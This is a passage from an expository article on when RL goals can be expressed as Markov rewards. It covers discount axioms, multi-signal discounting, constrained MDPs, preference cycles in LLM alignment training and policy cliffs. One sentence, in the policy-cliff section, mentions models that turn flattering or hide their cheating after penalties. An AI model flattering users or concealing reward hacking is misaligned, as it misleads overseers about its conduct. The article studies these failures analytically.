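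A Markov reward depends only on x. It exists only if adding a step to the front of a trajectory changes the utility in the regular way that the fifth axiom describes.

### Temporal γ-indifference

Write x·A for the lottery A with the step x added in front. Temporal γ-indifference requires each step x to have a number γ(x) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B,

q(x·A) + (1−q)B ~ q(x·B) + (1−q)A, where q = 1/(1 + γ(x)).

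Taking expected utilities, multiplying by 1 + γ(x) and rearranging gives

u(x·A) − u(x·B) = γ(x)·(u(A) − u(B)).

So adding x in front of two options multiplies the gap between them by γ(x), whatever the options are. The axiom uses mixtures because it must be stated in terms of preferences, and an indifference between two mixtures can express the ratio of two gaps.

The simplest case is γ(x) = 1. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two trips a passenger takes, and one of the trips has to start with a ten-minute wait. The axiom requires the passenger not to care which trip has the wait, even if one trip is much better than the other.

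Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(x) and a discount γ(x), both depending only on the step, such that

u(x·h) = r(x) + γ(x)·u(h)

for every trajectory h, with a utility of 0 for the empty trajectory. To get this formula from the axiom, let B be the empty trajectory, so that u(x·A) − u(x) = γ(x)·u(A), and call u(x) the reward. In the other direction, the reward cancels when we subtract u(x·B) from u(x·A), which leaves the equation for the gap.

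This formula shows why the taxi's product of rides breaks the fifth axiom. Suppose the taxi can either cross to B for one ride there or serve two rides in A. With no earlier rides, both options give a product of 0. After a first ride in A, crossing to B gives a product of 1, while staying in A still gives 0. No multiplier can turn the original gap of 0 into a gap of 1.

A multiplier between 0 and 1 can't reverse a preference either. Bowling and colleagues give an example in which an agent visits two states and should take a different action in each. If it takes action A in the first state, B is better in the second, and if it takes B first, A is better. Whichever action is better on its own, the preference reverses after the agent has taken that action.

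The discount can vary from step to step, so the theorem covers several kinds of objective. A discount of 1 at every step gives a plain total, a constant below 1 gives the usual discounted return, and a discount of 0 marks the end of an episode. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the axiom to a single fixed discount. Shakerinava and colleagues also fix the discount for agents with lexicographic preferences. Even with strict priorities, every reward on such an agent's list has the same discount factor.

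*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who expresses a goal as a Markov reward forces the goal to satisfy all five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate.

### Two earlier routes to the same formula

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had derived a similar formula from preferences over "prospects", each of which is a starting state together with a policy for acting from there. Pitis compares prospects, whose outcomes are still open, because it is unclear how to judge a finished trajectory. If a car runs a red light and nobody gets hurt, one person may judge the trip by what happened and another by what could have happened. Pitis admits that preferences over prospects are hard to observe, because a real agent only chooses between prospects that start in the same state.

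Pitis adds three axioms to the vNM four. The most important is dynamic consistency: the agent must rank plans for the future the same way just before an action as just after it. The other two make the agent ignore differences between policies that never affect what happens, and limit the influence of the distant future. Together the seven axioms imply that the utility of taking action a in state s and then following policy Π is

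U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a)·E[U(s′, Π)],

where s′ is the next state and the multiplier Γ is positive.

An example shows why the discount factor has to vary. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the high path is worth 50, staying on the middle path 0, and staying on the low path 100. The agent can jump down one path at a time but can't climb back up. Suppose the best plan from the high path is worth 70, and waiting one step before starting it is worth 60. With a fixed discount factor of 0.9, the reward for a step on the high path must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, so staying there forever is worth −3/(1 − 0.9) = −30 instead of 50. If the best plan from the middle path is worth 80, or 70 after a one-step wait, the same calculation gives −20 for staying there. Staying on the high path now ranks below staying on the middle one, and Pitis proves that no fixed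 discount factor below 1 avoids this reversal.

A varying discount solves the problem. On the high path, with a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, waiting one step is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 and staying forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50. On the middle path, with a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875, waiting one step is worth 70 and staying forever is worth 0.

The fixed-discount rewards of −3 and −2 still make the right policy optimal. For any fixed discount below 1, Pitis proves that exactly one reward function gives the optimal policy and the correct value for each action, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. But this reward function can rank suboptimal policies incorrectly.

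Pitis also allows the multiplier to exceed 1, as long as the distant future eventually stops mattering. Some economists had ruled this out because repeating a step with a multiplier above 1 could make utilities grow without limit. Pitis replies that an agent needn't value sequences that can't occur, such as a chess game in which one player makes the same pawn move forever. Bowling and colleagues keep the multiplier at or below 1.

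Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, returned to trajectories and needed only one extra axiom, memorylessness. For any past h and any lotteries A and B over what follows,

h·A ≽ h·B if and only if A ≽ B.

This condition looks weaker than temporal γ-indifference because it concerns only the order of A and B and not the size of the gap between them. But u(x·A) and u(A) then rank all lotteries identically, so by the vNM theorem the first is a positive multiple of the second plus a constant. The constant is the reward for x, and the multiple is a factor m(x) on the future return:

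u(x·h) = r(x) + m(x)·u(h).

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call an environment with such a reward and multiplier an affine-reward Markov decision process. Specifying one requires two numbers for each step, the reward and the multiplier, instead of one number for each trajectory. If the long-run values exist, at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state.

A plain sum of rewards, with every multiplier equal to 1, requires a stronger axiom called additivity. Under this axiom, the past must not change the order of futures or the size of the gaps between them. One consequence, which a designer can check directly, is that if part of a trajectory is fixed, the agent can optimise the rest while ignoring the fixed part. Additivity still allows a constant discount, because a discount of 0.9 has the same effect as a 10% chance at each step that the run ends.

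Bowling and colleagues later proved that memorylessness is equivalent to their axiom if the discount can exceed 1, and that additivity is equivalent to it if the discount is exactly 1.

| Result | What the preferences rank | Main condition beyond the vNM axioms | Factor on the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis (2019) | A state and a policy | Dynamic consistency | Positive, can exceed 1 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) | Trajectories | Memorylessness | Positive, can exceed 1 |
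| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) | Trajectories | Additivity | Exactly 1 |
| Bowling and colleagues (2023) | Trajectories | Temporal γ-indifference | Between 0 and 1 |

### A plan that the agent drops

Suppose a company trains a delivery van on two equally weighted signals, upkeep and deliveries. The discount factor is 0.9 for upkeep and 0.5 for deliveries. At step 2, the van can either visit the garage for 1 unit of upkeep or make 2 deliveries.

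At step 0, the garage is worth 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 and the deliveries are worth 0.5² × 2 = 0.5, so the van plans to visit the garage. At step 1, the garage is worth 0.9 and the deliveries are worth 1, so the van already prefers the deliveries. At step 2, neither option is discounted. The garage is worth 1 and the deliveries are worth 2, so the van makes the deliveries.

Both rankings satisfy the vNM axioms, so the plan is abandoned because the fifth axiom fails, not because independence does. With the values of 1 and 2, the garage is behind by 1. Adding one uneventful step in front reduces the deficit to 0.1, which would need a multiplier of 0.1. Adding a second puts the garage ahead by 0.31, which would need a multiplier of −3.1.

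The reversal happens because the van restarts both discounts at every step. An agent can easily end up doing this. If it learns one value per signal for each state, adds the two values and picks the action with the highest total, it restarts both discounts in every state.

Pitis shows how bad the result can be using the example of an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The table lists the total value of four plans.

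| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent decides to play today and start working tomorrow. The next day it faces the same table and makes the same decision, so it plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans by its own calculation.

Bowling and colleagues mention a similar pattern in people. Someone may prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but once the 100 days have passed, take the $100 rather than wait another day for the $110.

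### Why no fixed weights avoid it

In the 2023 paper, Pitis asks whether a better way of combining the signals could prevent such reversals. The answer is no, if the method has to meet all of these conditions:

- Each signal's ranking satisfies the vNM axioms and dynamic consistency, and so does the overall ranking.
- The overall ranking satisfies Pareto indifference, as in Harsanyi's theorem.
- The method works for any signals that meet the first condition, including signals with different discount factors.
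- Every signal has some influence on the overall ranking.

There must also be at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two.

The proof calculates the same quantity in two ways. Suppose an agent takes an action and then follows one of two policies. Let D1 be the difference between the policies on signal 1, measured just after the action, and let D2 be the difference on signal 2. By that theorem, the overall value is a weighted sum. If we discount each signal's difference first and then add, the overall difference before the action is

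w1·γ1·D1 + w2·γ2·D2.

If we add first and then apply the overall ranking's own discount γ, it is

γ·(w1·D1 + w2·D2).

The two results must agree for every pair of policies. For a pair that ties on signal 2 but not on signal 1, D2 is 0, so γ = γ1. For a pair that ties on signal 1 but not on signal 2, γ = γ2. The two signals must therefore have the same discount factor. In the van example, the overall discount factor would have to be both 0.9 and 0.5.

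The simplest way to avoid the result is to use one discount factor for all the signals. This loses nothing when the discount factors are there to make training easier and don't express anyone's preferences, which is often the case. But it isn't always an option. Pitis gives the example of a household robot that serves a married couple, who may well differ in patience, and leaves open whether there is some "objective" rate that the robot should apply to both of them.

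The other way to avoid the proof's conclusion is to drop an assumption that isn't on the list. The proof uses the same weights before and after the action, which makes sense only if the overall ranking ignores the past.

### Carrying the weights forward

Pitis's remedy is to let the weights depend on the history. After each step, the agent multiplies every signal's weight by that signal's own discount factor:

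new weight = old weight × discount factor.

The van starts with weights of 1 and 1. After two steps, the weights are 0.9² = 0.81 for upkeep and 0.5² = 0.25 for deliveries. The garage is then worth 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 and the deliveries are worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, the same as at the start, so the van keeps to its plan.

| Viewed from | Garage, weights reset | Deliveries, weights reset | Carried weights | Garage, weights carried | Deliveries, weights carried |
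|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| Step 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| Step 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.81 and 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.5 |

The remedy also stops the agent from procrastinating. After one step of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

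The reward now depends on the past, but adding one number per signal to the state makes it Markov again, as the running totals did for the taxi. Each number records how much that signal's weight has changed.

Only the ratio between the weights affects the van's choices, so the overall discount factor is still undetermined. The designer could set it to 0.9, the higher of the two, and keep the upkeep weight at 1 while the delivery weight is multiplied by 0.5/0.9 at each step. Or the designer could rescale the weights to add up to 1 at every step. The choice affects comparisons between situations with different histories. Pitis regards it as an ethical question and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

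### The most patient signal decides in the end

If each signal's discount factor is constant, the carried weights depend only on how many steps have passed, so a step counter is enough to determine them. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies this case using the example of two hotel owners. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Each earns $3 million a year from the hotel as it is. Renovating costs each owner $1 million, after which each earns $6 million a year.

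Alice would renovate at once and Bob never would. In the first year, postponing the renovation by a year costs Alice $0.67 million in discounted terms and gains Bob $1.67 million, so waiting increases the total. Alice's weight doubles relative to Bob's every year, so the ratio of Bob's gain to Alice's loss falls from 2.5 to 1.25 in the second year and 0.625 in the third. The best plan is therefore to wait two years and then renovate.

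| Plan | Total value to both owners ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Renovate at once | 13.00 |
| Wait one year | 14.00 |
| Wait two years | 14.11 |
| Wait three years | 14.00 |
| Never renovate | 13.50 |

An agent that reset the weights every year would always want to wait two more years, so it would never renovate. A policy that ignores the date can do slightly better by randomising. Renovating with probability 1/4 each year is worth 13.67. (Bahmani and colleagues attach the 1/4 to carrying on unchanged, but that would be worth only 13.25.)

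Alice and Bob receive identical payments, so the problem can arise even when people agree on what is good. Their combined weight on a dollar is 2 now, 1 in a year, 0.56 in two years and 0.33 in three. The first year of delay halves the value of a dollar, while the third reduces it by only 40%. Adding the discounted values of two people with constant but different discount factors can therefore produce an agent that is more impatient about immediate delays than later ones.

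Bahmani and colleagues use the growing influence of the patient party to find the best policy:

1. Find the policies that are best for the most patient party, and break ties in favour of the next most patient, and so on. The agent will eventually follow one of these.
2. Calculate how many steps must pass before no less patient party's gain can justify a departure from them.
3. Work backwards from that step to find the best action at each earlier one.

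For the hotel, the second stage gives log 2.5 / log 2 = 1.32, which rounds up to two years. The method is fast unless two discount factors are almost equal. In one example with factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, the calculation must cover 762 steps. The best policy that ignores the date performs worse and is harder to find. Bahmani and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

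The basic form of the solution was known much earlier. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1991) proved that, with finitely many states and actions, there is an optimal policy that changes over time at first and then follows a fixed rule. The journal version adds that policies which don't depend on time can fall short of the best value by a fixed amount, even if they randomise.

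### Should the first step decide forever?

With the carried weights, the agent never changes its mind, but the preferences it had at the first step govern everything it does later. After ten steps, upkeep counts about 357 times (1.8¹⁰) as much as deliveries in the van's decisions. That may be right for a ten-step errand, but it is harder to defend for a system that runs for decades and serves people who weren't there at the start. Pitis regards this as a strong argument against using dynamic consistency to fix a long-term policy.

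Pitis considers choosing the fixed policy that is best on average over all time steps. For the procrastinator this means always working, which is worth 3.00 at every step. But playing once before starting work would be better, because it is worth 3.20 to the first decision maker and leaves the later ones no worse off.

Pitis's compromise is "historical discounting", which gradually reduces the influence of the past. At each step the new weight is η times the carried weight plus (1 − η) times a fresh weight, where η lies between 0 and 1. With η = 1 the agent follows the remedy exactly, and with η = 0 it resets the weights at every step.

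Pitis calculated the effect in a version of the work-and-play problem in which the agent's tastes change. Over the first ten steps, the agent gradually stops caring about everyday play and comes to value play only as an occasional treat, after nine steps without it. With η = 0, the agent plays for five steps and then once every ten, which is worth 2.635 by its first-step preferences. With η = 1, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by the same preferences, but it never acts on its new taste. With η = 0.95, it plays once, works for 23 steps and then plays every tenth step. This is worth 3.163 by its first-step preferences, so letting the later preferences count reduces that value by about 1%.

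## Why can a violation leave an agent without a stable policy?

A stable policy is optimal, training settles on it, and the agent has no reason to abandon it midway. A fixed weighted sum normally has an optimal policy that the agent never has a reason to drop, but preferences that break the axioms may not. If the preferences form a cycle, every option loses to another, and training can keep switching between them. If the goal includes a budget, the best policy may be a random mix that no set of weights makes uniquely optimal, so training swings between extremes. An agent whose preferences break independence may make a plan and then refuse to carry it out. However, some violations cause none of these problems, and a policy can be unstable even when all the axioms hold.

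### What a fixed weighted sum guarantees

Suppose an environment has finitely many states and actions, the discount factor is below 1 and the weights are fixed. Then some optimal policy picks a single action in each state, without randomising or remembering the past. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* adds that the same policy is optimal from every starting state.

The value of an action in a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards. At the amber light, stopping is worth 0.95 and driving on is worth 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 4 = 0.90. Choosing between them by coin toss is worth the average of the two, so the agent loses nothing by always taking the best action.

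These values depend on the state and not on how the agent reached it, so the action that was best for a state when the agent made its plan is still best when the agent reaches that state. Training may fail to find the optimal policy, but it has a fixed target.

### Cycles can keep training moving

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, an agent that settles on any one of them could do better by switching. A random mix of the three can avoid this, but training may not settle on that mix.

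Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, studied this problem in language models that learn from comparisons. In each round, the current model writes some answers, people choose between pairs of them, and training makes the winning answers more likely. The updated model then writes answers for the next round. Chen and colleagues analyse a method called identity preference optimisation, because a simple formula gives the result of each round:

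new probability of answer i ∝ (reference probability of i) × exp(β·Wi).

Here Wi is the chance that answer i beats an answer drawn from the sampling pool, and β controls the size of the update. Training is meant to keep the current model close to a reference model. The setting α runs from 0, where the reference never changes, to 1, where the reference is always the current model. The setting f is the fraction of the sampling pool that comes from the current model instead of a fixed source.

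Suppose there are three possible answers. Answer 1 beats answer 2, answer 2 beats answer 3 and answer 3 beats answer 1, each 80% of the time. The model starts by giving them with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, the original reference gives them equal probabilities, and the settings are β = 8, α = 0.5 and f = 1. Answer 1 is common at first, so answer 3 wins many comparisons and reaches a probability of 61% after two rounds. Answer 2 then gains because it beats answer 3, and it reaches 67% after three rounds. This in turn helps answer 1, which reaches 81% after five. The swings grow over these rounds, so the model is not getting closer to a stable policy.

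For a symmetrical cycle like this one, in which each winner wins with probability ½ + a, Chen and colleagues prove that the policy oscillates around the even mix if

α² + a²β²f²/3 > 1

and the model starts close to the even mix, but not exactly at it. In the example a is 0.3, so oscillation begins when β exceeds 5. If half the pool came from a fixed source, the threshold would be 10. If α is 1, the even mix is unstable however small the updates are.

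They also give a condition under which training converges to a single policy from any starting point, whether or not the preferences contain a cycle:

α + (βf/2)·N < 1.

N measures the overall strength of the preferences and is the spectral norm of the table of win probabilities after subtracting ½ from each entry. In the example N is about 0.52, so the condition guarantees convergence for β below about 1.9. For β between 1.9 and 5, a model that starts near the even mix still returns to it, but the condition doesn't guarantee convergence from every starting point. An engineer can therefore stabilise training with smaller updates, more data from a fixed source or a reference that changes less.

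Chen and colleagues tested the formula on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored language-model answers on several qualities. For each pair of answers to a question, they picked one quality at random and converted the difference in scores into a win probability. This gave 118 sets of preferences with cycles and 4,924 with a consistent order. Over 3,000 simulated rounds, the cyclic sets produced larger oscillations on average as α or β·f increased, though the size varied a lot between sets. Randomly switching between qualities helped create the cycles, and no language model was trained in these simulations. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the formula behaves as predicted than that oscillation is common in practice.

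Without a cycle, the same process concentrates on the top answer. With α = 1 and a consistent order of preference, that answer's probability tends to 100%. This outcome is stable, and an agent maximising a utility would also choose the top answer, but a designer who wants varied answers may not like it.

### No penalty selects the right mix

The van's best policy under its budget is an even mix of Fast and Slow. With a fixed penalty on cost, Fast is better if the penalty is below 9, Slow is better if it is above 9, and the two tie at exactly 9.

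Engineers rarely know the right penalty in advance, so they often let training adjust it. After each round, the penalty λ, also called the Lagrange multiplier, changes according to the rule

new λ = λ + η·(expected cost − budget)

where η is a step size and λ can't fall below zero. The penalty rises when the policy is over budget and falls when it is under.

Suppose the step size η is 0.4 and λ is currently 8.9. Fast scores 10 − 8.9 = 1.1 and Slow scores 1, so the van drives fast. Its cost is 0.5 over the budget, so λ rises by 0.2 to 9.1. Now Fast scores 0.9, so the van drives slowly. Its cost is 0.5 under the budget, and λ falls back to 8.9. These two rounds repeat forever. A smaller step size makes the swings in λ smaller, but the policy still switches completely between Fast and Slow.

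The average over many rounds is exactly right, with a reward of 5.5 and a cost of 0.5. But if the engineers stop training and install the latest policy, they get either a van that uses twice its budget or one that earns a reward of 1.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give a multi-step example in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent monitors two regions, with a middle region between them. From the middle it must move to region 1 or region 2, and from either it can stay or return to the middle. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of regions 1 and 2, and otherwise as much time as possible in the middle. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability is optimal, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each region.

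No choice of weights makes this policy uniquely optimal. Let each step in the middle earn 1, each step in region 1 earn λ1 and each step in region 2 earn λ2. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the middle every second step, so it spends too little time in the other two regions combined. If either weight is above 1, staying forever in the region with the highest weight is optimal. If both equal 1, every step earns the same, so all policies tie, including the right one.

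Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such cases are probably widespread. For any fixed penalty, at least one of the best policies doesn't randomise. So if the constrained problem can only be solved by randomising, then at the right penalty, policies that solve the problem must tie for the highest reward with policies that don't. The multiplier rule moves the penalty towards the value at which this tie occurs.

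The swings can be wider when the policy learns gradually. In one simulation of the monitoring problem, a weight passed the switching point at about round 382,000, but the agent changed its behaviour only at about round 390,000. The weight kept growing in the meantime, so the agent broke the constraint for longer.

### Szepesvári's argument about the reward hypothesis

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the belief that the right penalty solves the problem the "scalarization fallacy". Szepesvári compares the problem to a game of rock, paper, scissors between Alice and Bob. If Bob plays all three moves equally often, every strategy gives Alice the same average winnings, so knowing his strategy doesn't help her choose her own. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win. She has to play the even mix because Bob then gains nothing by changing his strategy. Similarly,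 a constrained agent needs a policy that still works when the penalty can change in response.

Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is too limited for anyone whose problem starts with constraints, because a constrained problem generally can't be rewritten as a single-reward problem with the same states and actions. Bowling and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since a budget violates two of the axioms they require. The remaining disagreement is whether a goal with a budget is reasonable.

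The argument depends on accepting random policies, which can be hard to justify to customers or regulators. Szepesvári mentions websites and self-driving cars as cases where people may ask who is accountable for a random decision. The amount of randomness can be small, since with n constraints some optimal policy randomises in at most n states. If randomness is ruled out altogether, finding out whether any policy meets the constraints is NP-hard.

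Szepesvári also proposes stopping the oscillation by changing the policy slowly and the penalty quickly. If the van's chance of driving fast rises above one half, the penalty soon climbs above 9 and pushes the chance back down. If the chance drops below one half, the penalty soon falls and the chance rises again. The policy therefore stays near the even mix, while the penalty varies more. In a small simulation with two actions, the policy converged under this arrangement but kept oscillating when the speeds were reversed, as they were in most of the papers Szepesvári had seen. When the post appeared in 2020, though, Szepesvári had not seen a complete proof that the proposal works.

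### Getting one policy that converges

*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap between theory and practice. The usual guarantee for multiplier methods applies to a mixture of all the policies produced during training. To use this guarantee, an engineer must store every policy and pick one at random. The constraint then holds on average over the random pick, but the chosen policy may violate it badly.

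Their own method adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions. In a one-step problem with a bonus of strength τ, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(score/τ). Each penalty then has a single best policy, which changes smoothly with the penalty.

With τ = 0.2 and the same step size of 0.4, the van's penalty settles just below 9, and its distance from that value roughly halves in each round. Under the final policy, the van drives fast 50% of the time, drives slowly 49.7% of the time and stays parked 0.3% of the time. The expected reward is 5.497, so the entropy bonus reduces the reward very little here. With τ = 1, the van would stay parked 13% of the time and the reward would drop to 5.37.

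Lu and colleagues also shrink the penalty slightly at each update, which damps the swings further. They prove that the final policy comes within any chosen error ε of the best reward and of satisfying the constraints. If the policy is updated once per penalty update, their bound on the number of updates is proportional to 1/ε^3.5, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error multiplies it by about 11. If the method solves for the best policy almost exactly before each penalty update, halving the error multiplies the bound by only four, but the method is more cumbersome to run.

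The augmented Lagrangian, an older remedy from optimisation theory, adds an extra penalty for breaking the constraint. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) applies it to the same problem.

### Making the penalty part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues take a different approach and let the policy keep switching. Their method treats the multipliers as part of the state:

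1. During training, sample many values of the multipliers and train one policy that takes them as an input. For each value, the policy learns to maximise the corresponding weighted sum.
2. When the agent is in use, start the multipliers at zero and run the policy for a fixed number of steps.
3. Update the multipliers according to how far each signal was above or below its target, then repeat from step 2.

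Training is ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward for each setting of the multipliers. Unlike in the usual method, the multipliers keep changing after training ends.

The multipliers work as a memory. In the monitoring problem, the weight on region 1 records how far the agent's time there falls short of the requirement. When the shortfall is large enough, the agent goes to region 1 and stays until the shortfall shrinks. A fixed timetable would also work. Repeating the sequence middle, 1, 1, middle, 2, 2 gives each place a third of the time without any randomness, but it requires the agent to remember where it has been, which the multipliers record automatically.

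If some policy meets all the constraints by a positive margin and the signals are bounded, the agent meets every constraint in the long run with probability one. With a single constraint, its average reward is at most η·B²/2 below the best possible, where B is the largest possible gap between the constrained signal and its target. The van's cost is always within 0.5 of its budget, so with η = 0.4 the shortfall is at most 0.05.

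In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

These guarantees concern long-run averages, so a van run this way would still use twice its budget on about half its trips. That is fine if the budget limits a company's average fuel use over a year, but not if it limits the danger to passengers on each trip.

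### Refusing to follow the coin

Even if its designers accept randomness, the van may still abandon its plan. Suppose it plans to toss a coin in the garage, then drive fast on heads and slowly on tails. The plan meets the budget only until the coin lands on heads. If the van reapplies the budget then, it drives slowly instead. It therefore drives slowly whichever way the coin lands, and this policy is worth only 1, compared with 5.5 for the original plan.

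The result is even worse if the van can toss the coin any number of times. After either heads or tails, another toss is worth 5.5 and meets the budget, while driving slowly is worth only 1. The van therefore tosses again every time, never leaves the garage, and earns 0.

The van drops its plan because the budget violates independence. The original plan differs from always driving slowly only when the coin lands on heads. The van prefers the original plan before the toss, but once the coin has landed on heads, it prefers to drive slowly. The delivery van with two discount factors also dropped its plan, but because it violated the fifth axiom.

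A van that sticks to its original plan without recalculating avoids the problem. But if the coin lands heads, the van takes the option it would rank last of the three if it recalculated at that point.

*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) shows that there may be no optimal policy if "optimal" means best from every point the agent can reach. In a simplified version of the paper's example, an agent acts twice, each time either pressing a button or waiting. A fair coin is flipped after each action. If it is certain that the agent waited first and that the first flip landed heads, more presses are better. Otherwise, fewer presses are better.

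At the start, nothing can make heads certain, so the best plan is never to press. But once the agent has waited and seen heads, pressing is best. So no policy is best both from the start and from that point on. The ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive, so those two axioms don't guarantee an optimal policy.

### Some violations are harmless

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an optimal policy exists under weaker conditions than the four axioms. For a task with finitely many steps, actions and observations, a complete, transitive and "consistent" ranking is enough, even if it violates continuity. Consistency means that if B is at least as good as A, then mixing each with the same C, in the same proportion, leaves B's mixture at least as good as A's. Mixing can turn a strict preference into a tie, which independence forbids, but it can't reverse it.

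The proof works backwards from the end of the task. At the last decision, completeness and transitivity ensure that some action is at least as good as all the others, so the agent takes it. At the decision before that, each action leads to a lottery over situations for which the proof has already found the best continuation. Consistency ensures that using those continuations can't make the lottery worse. The agent again takes the best action, and the same step repeats back to the first decision. The resulting policy is deterministic and is best from every point the agent can reach.

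In one example, a designer regards some event as an unacceptable risk and prefers any policy with no chance of it to any policy with some chance. The designer ranks safe policies by expected utility and risky ones only by how likely the event is. Like an infinite crash penalty, this ranking breaks independence and continuity, so no expected reward can represent it, but it still has an optimal policy.

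The table applies their conditions to the rules discussed earlier.

| Rule | Complete and transitive? | Consistent? | Optimal policy guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strict priorities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infinite penalty for a crash | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Budget on expected cost | Yes | No | No |
| Number of targets reached | Yes | No | No |
| Lowest expected signal | Yes | No | No |
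| Majority of signals | Not transitive | Yes | No |
| Signals with no agreed weights | Not complete | Yes | No |

Losing continuity alone therefore doesn't prevent an agent from having a stable policy. For example, a van company that puts low cost strictly first will choose to drive slowly every time. But a stable policy may not be useful. If the penalty for a crash is infinite and every policy carries some risk of one, all policies tie as optimal.

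The conditions need to hold only for trajectories that can occur in the environment, so a "No" in the last column doesn't guarantee a problem. For example, a budget causes no problem if no available trip can exceed it.

The theorem covers agents that can remember everything. An agent with limited memory also needs, for each group of histories it can't tell apart, one action that is best for all of them. There may be no such action, even if the four axioms hold. In the earlier example with the product of two totals, an agent whose totals so far are (0, 10) should choose a future worth (10, 0) over one worth (1, 1). If its totals were (10, 0) instead, it should choose (1, 1). An agent that can't remember which totals it has can't choose correctly in both cases.

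### Policies can jump when the axioms hold

Sudden changes in behaviour don't prove that the axioms have failed. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies how the optimal policy changes when the reward changes slightly. The optimal values of actions change smoothly. If no reward changes by more than δ, no action's optimal value changes by more than δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, changing the rewards by at most 0.01 changes the values by at most 0.1.

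The optimal policy can jump where two actions tie for best. With a fixed penalty of 8.99, the van should always drive fast, and with 9.01 it should always drive slowly, even though each penalty gives a fixed weighted sum that satisfies all four axioms. Randomising equally among tied actions doesn't remove the jump. If ten actions tie and a tiny bonus makes one of them better, its probability goes from 10% to 100%. The policy doesn't jump if each state has only one best action and this stays true under small changes to the reward.

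Xu argues that ties are common in language models because a question often has many acceptable answers. A reward for correctness alone gives long and short correct answers the same score, so even a very small penalty on length makes the short answer strictly better. Engineers can use this deliberately to set a format or style. Xu also proves that the same jumps occur when the reward is a weighted sum of several reward models, even if the weights depend on the state.

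Xu interprets several known failures this way, such as models that suddenly become flattering or that hide their cheating after engineers penalise it. The theorems show that a small change in reward can cause a large change in the optimal policy, but not that this happened in those cases, where training may have been far from any optimum.

An entropy bonus prevents this sudden change in policy, as it did for the van's multiplier. Xu proves that with a bonus of strength τ, changing the rewards by at most δ shifts at most δ/(2τ(1 − γ)) of the action probability in any state. With τ = 0.2, raising the van's penalty from 8.99 to 9.01 lowers its chance of driving fast from about 51% to 49%, instead of from 100% to 0%. However, the agent sometimes takes actions it estimates to be worse. The bonus stabilizes the policy by violating the independence axiom, since it can make the agent strictly prefer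 a coin toss to either of its outcomes.

An agent that jumps across a cliff loses little by its own standard, because the old and new policies score almost the same under the reward. But when the van swings between Fast and Slow under a budget, neither policy is close to the best by the standard of the constrained goal. Fast breaks the budget, and Slow gives up 4.5 of the 5.5 points available.

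## Should a designer's goals obey the axioms at all?

A designer whose goal breaks an axiom can see this as a fault in the goal or as a limit of scalar reward. Arguments that the goal is at fault show that an agent that breaks the axioms may give something up and get nothing in return, or may prefer to be replaced by an agent that behaves differently. But these arguments assume that an agent's choices depend only on the options it still has. An agent that also considers options it gave up or never received can often avoid these problems. Whether the goal breaks an axiom also depends on what counts as an outcome, because preferences that break an axiom under one description of the outcomes can satisfy it under another.

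### Paying to go round in a circle

The blog post *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* gives the usual case for the axioms in two steps. The first is that, by the vNM theorem, anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility breaks an axiom. The second is that anyone who breaks an axiom is disposed to make a series of choices sure to leave them worse off than they could have been. This second step relies on "money pumps", series of trades that an agent accepts one by one but that leave it worse off overall.

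*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* gives a simple money pump for cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent starts with an apple and prefers chocolate to an apple, bread to chocolate, and an apple to bread.

1. A trader offers chocolate for the apple plus a small fee. The agent prefers chocolate, so there is some fee it will pay.
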